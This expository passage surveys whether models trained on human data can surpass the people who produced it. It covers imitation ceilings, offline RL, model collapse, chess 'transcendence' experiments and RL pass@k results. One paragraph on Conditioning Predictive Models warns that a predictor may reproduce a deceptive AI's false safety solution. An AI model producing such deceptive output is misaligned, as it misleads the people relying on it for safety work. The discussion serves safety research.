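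Several things could have caused the shortfall. A game lasts for thousands of actions, so small errors can compound. The best players' 16,000 games were also less than 2% of the number used in the first stage, so the imitator may still have played more like the weaker majority. Vinyals and colleagues limited the program's speed and delayed its reactions, so it did not play under quite the same physical constraints as its demonstrators. These limits cannot account for most of the gap, because the final version reached about 6,000 under the same limits.

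Human data also helped the final version. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it switches to aircraft, so it is very unlikely to discover a good air strategy by trial and error. Vinyals and colleagues therefore penalised the program for departing too far from human play, and sometimes rewarded it for following strategies from human games. They describe this use of human data as critical.

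### What a fixed data set covers

Offline RL is an alternative to imitation when a fixed data set includes rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains its appeal in medicine and education, where trial and error would mean trying doubtful decisions on real patients or students, but records of past decisions already exist.

What such a method can learn depends on how well the data cover what the best policy does. Researchers often measure this coverage with a number C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a combination of situation and action and how often that combination appears in the data. If the data come from the best policy, C* is 1. If the best policy spends 10% of its time on a combination that makes up 0.1% of the data, C* is at least 100. If the best policy needs an action that never appears in the data, C*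 is infinite.

The squirrel example in the 2021 paper is a case of infinite C*. Building a nut harvester requires actions that squirrels never perform, such as welding an engine to a frame. More squirrel video would not help, because those actions would still have a frequency of zero. The recordings might still show where nuts fall and how hard their shells are, which would be useful to an engineer who already knew how to build machines.

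The fourth premise of Silver and colleagues, that the data must already largely solve the problem, is right if the solution can be scattered across the data, but too strict if it means that one demonstrator must have solved the whole problem. Jiang and Xie consider an environment with one situation and two actions, where the data come from someone who chose by flipping a coin. The chance that a record of 100 steps matches any particular plan is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so a method that needs records of whole plans would need an impossible amount of data. But a few hundred steps are enough to estimate how well each action works, which is all there is to learn. Methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation need data that cover the parts of a good plan, but the parts can come from different records. This is how dynamic programming could combine the walk to the kitchen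 with the dishwasher from another evening.

The data rarely cover every situation and action. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a range of data sets, from pure expert demonstrations, which suit imitation, to data that cover all situations and actions evenly, which suit ordinary offline RL. For data sets in between, the usual solution is pessimism, which *A Tutorial* (2025) describes as penalising the estimated value of situations and actions that the data do not cover well. Suppose a robot's records show that one way of cleaning an oven scored 10 on its only trial, while another averaged 8 over 100 trials. With a penalty of 5 divided by the square root of the number of trials, the scores become 5 and 7.5, so the robot chooses the method with more trials. A learner that applies such a penalty can be expected only to do about as well as a policy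 that the data cover, not to find the best policy overall.

### When offline RL beats imitation

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two approaches on the same amount of data. They assumed that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, as when an agent either succeeds or fails. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds on how far each method falls short of the best policy are

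imitation: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N,

offline RL: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N,

where S is the number of possible situations, H is the effective length of an episode and N is the number of recorded steps.

As N grows, every term shrinks towards zero except the first term for imitation, which does not contain N. That term measures how much worse the demonstrators are than the best policy, so it is another form of the imitation ceiling. With H = 100 and C* = 1.01, it is already 0.5, half of the total reward.

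When C* is exactly 1, the permanent term disappears and imitation does as well as any method can. Kumar and colleagues prove that every offline learner can then fall short by about SH/N. The learner can go wrong only in situations missing from the data, and the recorded rewards don't show what to do there. So offline RL has no advantage over imitation if a perfect expert supplied all the data and the learner knows nothing more about the environment.

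Kumar and colleagues identify conditions under which offline reinforcement learning (RL) has an advantage over imitation, even when the data come from a good but imperfect expert. One important condition is that only a few situations are critical. For example, a robot crossing a room can take almost any path as long as it goes through the door. An imitator learns to copy every step of the expert's path equally, while offline RL can use rewards to learn that only the doorway matters. Noisy data can also help offline RL, because detours and mistakes cover more situations. On long tasks, it can learn more from sufficiently noisy data than an imitator can from the same amount of expert data.

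Experiments in mazes, robotic manipulation and Atari games confirmed these predictions, though the offline methods needed careful tuning. Earlier experiments by other groups had produced mixed results, some favouring imitation.

All these advantages depend on recorded rewards, which ordinary text lacks. A web page does not usually record whether its advice worked or its argument was sound. Someone could add scores afterwards, but the model would then be learning from the scores as well as from human behaviour. The permanent term therefore remains when a model is pre-trained on raw text.

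### How much human text is left

More data can bring an imitator closer to its demonstrators, but the supply of human text limits imitation separately from its quality. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the stock of public human text, adjusted for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on it, is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that if data sets keep growing at the same rate, models will be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

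DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens, some of which were images, are about 15% of the central estimate of 300 trillion. If the company doubled its data every year, it would reach that figure in under three years. The estimate excludes private messages and documents, and developers can also reuse data. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on fresh text, but that further repetition helped less and less.

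The amount of training text does not change the imitation ceiling. In the bounds of Kumar and colleagues, more data shrinks the terms that contain N but does not change the permanent term. A model trained on ten times as many amateur Go games would predict amateurs' moves better, but its ceiling would be the same. New text also helps when it covers something the old text did not, such as a rare language or an unusual repair. Text on these subjects may run short well before the total supply does.

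### Training on model-generated text

Developers can also have models write more training text. The best-known warning against this is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The text got worse with each generation, and by the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

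Training models on text written by earlier models can degrade them, partly because rare facts disappear. If a model includes a fact in 1% of its texts, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 texts contains it. If none does, a model trained only on those texts cannot recover the fact, and the next generation loses other facts in the same way. Each model's learning errors also carry over to the next, so the data drift towards the outputs to which the models assign the highest probability.

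The main reply is that developers can keep the human text. Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping 10% of the original data made the decline much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared models trained only on the newest generation of data with models trained on all the data accumulated so far. In linear regression, a simple mathematical model, replacing the data adds the same amount of error every time, so the error after ten generations is ten times the error after one. If the data accumulate, the k-th generation adds only 1/k² as much error as the first. The total after ten generations is about 1.55 times the error of the first, and it never exceeds 1.65 times. Their experiments with small language models, and with models of images and molecules, showed the same pattern.

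Accumulation prevents a runaway decline, but it does not make generated text as good as human text. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues analysed another regression model in which a fixed share of the data is synthetic. They found that even when this share is small, enlarging the whole data set can eventually stop reducing the error. Their result assumes that the synthetic data are of lower quality and unfiltered.

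Imitation has a ceiling because a perfect imitator's output has the same distribution as the human text it learned from. An unfiltered sample therefore adds no information about what people do or which of their answers are right, and an imperfect imitator loses some of the information in the text. Filtering adds information that the human text did not have if something other than the model selects the good samples. For example, developers can keep only the answers that pass a test, and DeepMind's AlphaProof trains on proofs that a proof checker has accepted.

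## How models trained on human data can exceed the humans

An imitator that samples actions at the probabilities it has learned can only match its demonstrators' average performance. Yet a single chatbot can talk competently about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, which few of the people who wrote its training text could do. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model trained only to imitate can outperform all of its demonstrators. It can average out their errors, select the right expert for each question, or combine knowledge that is spread across several experts.

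To test these, the researchers took the structure of a network of facts from Wikidata, an online database, and gave everything in it a fictional name so that a language model could not already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with their own share of the facts, wrote paragraphs about this invented world. The researchers then trained language models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete sentences, such as one stating a person's occupation.

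### Averaging out errors

Suppose a model learns chess from the games of many players and is tested on ten positions. In eight of them, 70% of the players find the best move, and the other 30% split evenly among three weaker moves. In the other two, only 20% find the best move, and 80% make the same blunder. The players average 60% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2), and so does a model that plays each move as often as they do. A model that always plays the most common move gets the eight easier positions right and the two hard ones wrong, so it scores 80%. If every player would score below 80%, the model beats them all, even though its training included no information about which moves were good.

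A setting called temperature, τ, controls how strongly a model favours its most likely option. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The table applies this to the ten positions.

| Temperature | Best move found, eight easier positions | Best move found, two hard positions | Average score |
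|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 44% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 77% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model worse in the hard positions, because the most common move there is the blunder. Adding more players with the same blind spot would not raise the score above 80%. But the best move only has to be more common than each of the other moves. If the 80% of players who went wrong had split evenly among eight different moves, the best move would have been the most common, at 20% against 10% for each of the others, and the model would have scored 100%.

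Averaging therefore requires the demonstrators' errors to be mostly independent. In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each simulated expert had correct beliefs about only 20% of the facts and random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 such experts, about 20 gave the right answer to any question, while the wrong answers were scattered. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

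Averaging weakens the third premise of the 2021 argument, that imitation may be confined to behaviour already in the data. The moves are all in the data, but no player makes so many good ones in a row. Averaging does little to weaken the second premise, which concerns goals that no human pursues. The most common chess move tends to be good because most players are trying to win. If the goal were to lose as slowly as possible while giving away every pawn, there would be no reason to expect the most common move to help.

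### The chess experiment

The idea of transcendence comes from a chess experiment. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the online server Lichess. Each model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

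The researchers then had the models play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the first model's rating is given as nearer 1450 elsewhere in the paper. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to score about 93% of the available game points. These two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

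For the model capped at 1000, Zhang and colleagues also used Stockfish to judge individual moves in 100 games against its lowest level.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's top move | Chose one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain in winning chances was only about 2 percentage points. In most positions the temperature made little difference, but in a few it raised the model's chances by more than 5 points. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment, each in their own way.

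Zhang and colleagues suggest that the highest cap gave no gain because a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not play like a 2000 who makes random mistakes. If so, stronger players more often share the same errors, as in the two hard positions. To test this, the researchers measured how varied the players' choices were in positions that came up more than 100 times, and found that variety fell as the cap rose. The evidence is thin because it compares only three data sets and leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. Both successful models also stopped near 1500, which may be the limit for a network of this size that isn't given the board position.

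Zhang and colleagues proved that, when all the experts face the same situations equally often, a model cannot outperform the best of them without lowering the temperature. They also proved that a model trained on a single expert can outperform that expert. If the expert knows the best answer but sometimes chooses at random, the model will still rank the best answer first, so at a low enough temperature it will outperform the expert by avoiding the random choices.

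### Selecting the right expert

A model can outscore the experts it learned from without lowering the temperature if they write mainly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test divided evenly between the two fields, each scores 60%. Suppose also that the lawyer wrote 90% of the training text about law and the cryptographer wrote the other 10%, with the shares reversed for cryptography. A model that samples faithfully from this text will answer a legal question as the lawyer would 90% of the time and as the cryptographer would 10% of the time. It scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%, in both fields.

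This is consistent with the imitation ceiling. If the two experts write equal amounts, each is also right 84% of the time in what they choose to write. The model matches their average on those questions, but the test includes many questions that each expert would normally leave to the other.

If both experts wrote equally about everything, the model would score 60%, and if each wrote mostly about the other's field, it would score 36%. Abreu and colleagues express the condition for two experts, a and b, as

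E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0,

where rₐ(x) is expert a's average score on question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that a piece of training text about x came from a. On average, the expert who is better on a question must also be the one who writes more about it. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, for both fields.

Their experiment divided the invented world into 5,000 subjects, and each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Another setting controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. At its strictest, an expert included a fact with a probability equal to their accuracy on that subject. At its loosest, they had a 20% chance of including a fact from a subject they knew nothing about. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect at both levels of knowledge, and it rose consistently as the experts kept more closely to the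 subjects they knew.

Real text does not always meet this condition. For example, Lin, Hilton and Evans used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. In such cases, a prompt can help select correct answers, as the one about a careful professor did.

### Combining what different experts know

One expert may know which town a novelist was born in, and another may know who the town's mayor is. Neither can name the mayor of the novelist's birthplace, but a model trained on the writing of both has the facts needed to do so.

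Abreu and colleagues tested this with a larger model, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Each expert knew only one subject and made no mistakes. The training text contained single facts and 80,000 sentences that linked two facts from the same subject, which were included to show the model the form of the test questions. The test questions linked facts from different subjects, so no single expert could have answered them.

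| Method | Correct answers to questions that no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple associations | 20% |
| Single facts and linked facts | 34% |
| The same, with single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step | Over 60% |

The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in linking them. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of linked examples in training. The researchers think the examples must be numerous and varied enough that a general rule is simpler than memorising every answer. This is hard to achieve because each expert knows only a limited number of linked facts. Early tests suggested that a bigger model would help little.

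The largest gain came from having the model name the intermediate step, in this example the town, before answering. This splits one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert can answer. The method relies more on selection than on combination inside the network, but the user still gets the mayor's name. Models that reason in writing can repeat it over many steps.

### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

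The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training on human text can require abilities that the writers did not have, because predicting a text is often harder than writing it.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The person who made the list could start from 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that processes the page from left to right has to factorise 8,633 to predict what follows. For large primes, no known method makes this practical on an ordinary computer. A similar list could give the output of a hash function, followed by the original text. A hash function scrambles text in a way that is easy to compute and very hard to undo, so predicting the text would be much harder for the model than producing the list was for the writer.

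Ordinary writing is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a model has to predict the results from the methods. Journalists report events that perhaps nobody could have forecast. Yudkowsky cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causes that produced it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of doctors facing a new disease. They can record that a patient who farms bats came in with a cough and later had a fever, without understanding why. A model that has to predict the fever from the earlier notes does better if it has learned how the disease develops.

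The imitation ceiling doesn't apply to these cases because it assumes that the imitator sees everything relevant that the demonstrator saw. The list-maker has information hidden from the model, like the expert who knew which box held the prize, but here the model can calculate it. A model that matched the list-maker's accuracy would have an ability the list-maker lacked.

Such an ability may not show in what the model writes. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who can predict and act out a person's mistakes without being as error-prone herself. If a user asks a model for a doctor's diagnosis of the new disease, the most accurate prediction of what the doctor would say may be a wrong diagnosis, even if the model could have forecast the patient's symptoms correctly. To draw on this ability, the user has to ask for something the model can predict better by using its knowledge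 of the disease, such as next week's case notes, or a developer has to train the model further.

The main criticism in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is that an objective with no upper limit is little guide to what a real system will achieve. Many people want to predict lottery numbers but can't. The critic also pointed out that human brains learn partly by predicting sensory input. Predicting it perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood, and human intelligence falls far short of that. How far a system gets depends on its design and the limits on its computing power.

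A rough calculation supports the critic. If prime factors of large numbers make up one token in a billion, and predicting them perfectly would reduce the loss on each by 10, the average loss over all text would fall by 0.00000001. An improvement of 0.001 on every token would reduce it 100,000 times as much, so training will use the network's limited capacity for common patterns long before factorising. Case notes and experimental results are a more promising source of unusual ability, because they are common and understanding their causes helps the network predict many documents.

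Yudkowsky replied that the post was meant to rebut a narrower claim, that a system trained to imitate human text cannot become more capable than the text. The critic agreed that this claim is false but did not accept the post's argument against it. A reviewer who later defended *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made the point more carefully, saying that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. This is correct, and it removes one reason to expect a ceiling, but it does not show that any particular model will pass human level. Another reviewer said that the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers no longer trained their models on human text alone.

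### Predicting people who are not in the data

In the example of the three cleaners, no prompt could raise an imitator's average above that of the best cleaner. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a more capable model that has learned enough about how the world produces text to predict people it has never observed. A developer could give it evidence that an outstanding team had begun a research project and ask for the report the team would publish a year later. Hubinger and colleagues think such prompts might obtain any work that a group of highly capable people could do in about five years under perfect conditions, even if no such group has ever existed.

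This would also weaken the second premise of the 2021 argument, at least in part. People can work towards goals they do not share, so the model could predict what engineers would do if someone hired them to build a nut harvester. The model would be less useful to a machine with a body unlike any that people have controlled.

The paper sets a limit at what any conceivable human or group of humans could do. The limit arises because the model treats a prompt as evidence about who wrote the text. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game would have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. If a developer asks for something that no human could write, the most likely author is an AI, and the model will predict what that AI would write.

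Suppose a model starts from the assumption that AI systems write one document in 1,000, and that 1% of AI documents reach a certain standard. If 1% of human documents also reach it, asking for that standard leaves the probability of an AI author at 0.1%. If only one human document in a million reaches it, the probability rises to

0.001 × 0.01 / (0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001) = 0.91.

As AI systems write more of the internet, the starting probability rises, and more modest requests begin to have the same effect.

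Hubinger and colleagues warn that the AI whose output a model predicts might be hostile. A model asked for a complete solution to a hard problem in AI safety might predict the kind of false solution that a deceptive AI would publish. This limits what developers can safely obtain from a predictor by choosing what it predicts, not how accurate its predictions can become. Hubinger and colleagues expect that developers will need other methods to go beyond this limit. Their proposal also assumes that the model already has the ability that the prompt calls for, so it cannot show that imitation would produce that ability.

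### Skills that nobody in the data has

Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover skill discovery, the most ambitious kind of improvement, in which a model finds an ability that the demonstrators lacked and could not have assembled from what they knew. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. Lower temperatures may even make discovery less likely. If only 1% of players find a brilliant move in a position where 70% prefer an ordinary one, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the brilliant move's probability to about 0.02%. Models trained with reward have made discoveries, but those discoveries do not show what imitation alone can do.

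People often discover things by learning for years and building each idea on earlier ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and observes that most current AI systems do not have this ability built in. Byrnes argued in February 2026 that imitators would never reach superintelligence, and in March he gave a more specific reason: a model cannot acquire the ability to learn continually by imitating someone who has it.

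Byrnes imagines a transformer that learns to imitate a deep Q-network, a reinforcement learning program, playing the Atari game Breakout. The program starts with random moves and improves over a million steps by adjusting its weights, while the transformer learns to predict the program's moves. A developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it keep playing. The original program would keep improving over the next 10 million moves, but Byrnes expects that the transformer would not find strategies much better than those it had observed.

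With unlimited computing power, an ideal imitator could search through every possible program until it found the learning algorithm that explained the moves. A real transformer has the much harder task of reproducing the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights using only its own temporary activations. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to know the result of those changes is to make them, and a system that does so is running the learning algorithm instead of imitating it.

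To compare language models with human learners, Byrnes proposes training a model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then putting several textbooks on the subject into its context window, the text it can read at one time. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. A reader has to understand matrices before eigenvectors, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another before it produces each token. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

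One commenter replied that a model can escape this limit by writing notes. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so a model could work out what a matrix is, write down a clear explanation, and start from that explanation next time. Byrnes answered that the notes are only another textbook. A student given her own future notes would still need weeks of study to understand them, because her understanding comes from changes in her brain. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that pre-training might not teach it, but thought reinforcement learning could. The ability would then come from reward, which fits Byrnes's claim about imitation, though Byrnes doubts that reward would be enough either.

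Others asked whether a long enough context could replace weight updates. As a transformer reads, it stores activations that it can use when processing later tokens, and these could in principle serve the same function as updated weights. Byrnes thinks this would fail even if the context held all 10 million moves. He accepts that a model can imitate a small number of learning steps this way, but gives no figure for how many. Without one, his argument is persuasive about learning on the scale of a century of science, but much less so about an afternoon spent learning an unfamiliar program, which may be all that a particular job requires.

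Another objection is that the fault lies with the transformer, not with imitation. A recurrent network carries an internal state from each step to the next, so it can keep revising what it has learned for as long as it runs. Byrnes grants that a large enough state could imitate another system's weights, but does not believe training would ever find such a solution at a useful scale. One commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing between slot machines. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. The algorithm only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, which is a far simpler task than learning a science.

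*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) goes further by training a network to act as a continual-learning algorithm, rather than by imitation. The network's internal memory works like a set of fast-changing weights. It was tested on small image collections, including one of handwritten digits, and according to the paper the method still needs to be scaled up.

Byrnes has suggested a direct test of whether an imitator can learn how to learn. Researchers would record a learning program's progress, stop recording well before the program reached its best play, and train an imitator on that record. The imitator would pass if it kept improving beyond everything in its data. A commenter offered a published graph as an example, but withdrew it after realising that the imitator had probably trained on later and better play than the graph showed.

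## What reward-driven learning adds to a model trained on human data

A model trained to imitate people can combine what they knew and average out their mistakes, but it has no reliable way to discover a skill that none of them had. Training it with rewards might provide one. Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer with a known one.

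### How the reward changes the model

A training step works as follows:

1. The model receives a problem and writes a group of answers to it, say eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. GRPO, the method used as the baseline in the ECHO experiments, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
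4. A small change to the network's weights makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success gets more weight. The model learns from whichever of its own attempts passed the check, without seeing anyone else's solution.

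Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to an answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training, the quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β × KL(π, π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is then

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the quantity to maximise, which becomes β ln Z − β KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best when π equals π*.

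According to the formula, training should multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor relative to the wrong ones. With β at 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the original model wrote an elegant proof a tenth as often as a clumsy one, the optimal model does too, because both proofs get a reward of 1. An answer that had zero probability in the original model stays at zero, however high its reward.

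Dropping the penalty does not remove this last restriction, since the algorithm can reinforce only answers that the model writes. But an exact zero is rare, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even choosing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. In practice, the limit is how many answers developers can sample. The table compares the formula's optimum with the chance that 64 samples include at least one correct solution.

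| Original probability of a correct solution | Probability at the optimum (β = 0.1) | Chance of at least one in 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 47% |
| 0.0001 | 69% | 0.6% |
| 0.000001 | 2.2% | 0.006% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the ideal policy would solve the problem most of the time, but training will probably never sample a correct answer. If all the sampled answers fail, the average reward and every advantage are zero, so the problem has no effect on the reward part of the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and point out that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

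### Reaching rarer solutions

The 0.6% figure applies to a single problem in isolation. In one pass through a training set of 10,000 such problems, the model will solve about 64. Whether reinforcing those successes helps with the other problems depends on how far the model generalises. If the successes share a technique that the other problems also need, reinforcing it makes the model more likely to use it on those problems too.

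A curriculum uses the same effect deliberately by starting with easier problems. Suppose a proof needs two tricks, and the model uses each at the right moment with probability 0.01, independently of the other. It will find the full proof with probability 0.0001. On easier problems that need only one of the tricks, 64 samples will contain at least one success 47% of the time. If training on those problems raises the probability of each trick to 0.5, the model will find the full proof with probability 0.25.

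Another option is to reward partial solutions. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs in Q, a language for financial databases that is rare in public code. A program that passed two of its five tests earned 0.4, and one that passed all five earned a bonus of 2. With this reward, plain GRPO raised the share of valid programs from 3.1% to 89.1%, but the model fully solved only 5.0% of problems.

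Agashe and colleagues then put two worked examples at the beginning of half the training prompts and steadily reduced that share to zero by the end of training. The trained model solved 26.3% of the problems without examples, although fewer of its programs were valid (80.9%). The examples made early successes more likely, and rewarding those successes made them more frequent. With a different RL algorithm, however, the same method lowered a model's success rate at manipulating matrices from 8.7% to 1.7%.

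### Whether RL creates abilities or sharpens existing ones

The formula for π* suggests a deflationary view of all this, on which RL only makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already have written. Researchers test this view with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is its ordinary average score. To estimate pass@k for a problem, they usually draw a larger number of samples, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random choice of k samples would include at least one of them:

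pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and that after RL it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 over the two problems rises from 11% to 45%, while its average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

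Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the models they started from overtook them as k grew. Those starting models were base models for mathematics and instruction-tuned models for coding and visual reasoning. The table shows how one 7-billion-parameter model performed on competition problems as it trained on them.

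| GRPO training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Given many attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. The RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to the hardest solvable AIME problems, and for five of the six clear cases they found at least one answer with valid reasoning.

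"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that current RL methods leave a model's reasoning within the bounds of its base model. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the entire pass@k curve, which shows the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. This complicates the argument of the 2021 paper "Reward is enough", because imitation extended the model's range and reward did not, though the stronger model had itself been through RL.

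Mingjie Liu and colleagues disagreed in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that RL can, if run for long enough, teach a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result, but in their runs pass@256 fell as training continued.

Cai and colleagues tried to expand the set of problems a model can solve. They sampled each training problem up to 256 times to find those that a model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote detailed solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the student trained first on the solutions and then with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, across five models and three sets of test problems. Plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a base model had failed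 a test problem in all 256 attempts. The model trained in three rounds solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded.

This is weaker evidence for reward than the title of Cai and colleagues' paper suggests. Training on the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation, and the experiment did not test that training without RL. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models had already learned from the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model, yet it solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems in 256 attempts, while an older model of similar size without that training solved 40.0%. Something in the test setup, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have lowered some models' scores, and part of the improvement may have come from learning to work within it.

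The results for plain RL in the same experiment also varied widely around their average of −0.5. One model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, while another's fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on a broader set of 500 problems. So the base model does not always outperform the RL-trained model when both are given enough attempts.

### A grammar in which every step can be checked

Nobody can be sure whether an ordinary language model's apparently new method was already in its training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by creating the data themselves. They invented a grammar of 20 symbols in which a symbol can expand into a string, such as b into dff, and the string can contract back into the symbol. They trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions.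 Its task in the RL stage was to contract a long string into the symbol it came from, and the reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

The model could write only 256 tokens, which was enough to contract the string one rule at a time on the easiest problems. At each higher level of difficulty, the step-by-step solution exceeded the limit by one more step, so the model needed shortcuts. One kind merges consecutive steps. If ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, then bae can go straight to a. Another kind makes two independent contractions at once, and neither kind appeared in the pre-training data.

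The pre-trained model attempted each problem 1,024 times. It solved 62.5% at the lowest of the five levels, 18.75% and 6.25% at the next two, and none of the 32 problems at the top two levels. After RL, the model could solve problems at the top levels within 16 attempts, although RL had included only the lower three. Its early successes were mostly single-rule contractions. Valid merged steps began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single ones by about 12,500. By the end, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

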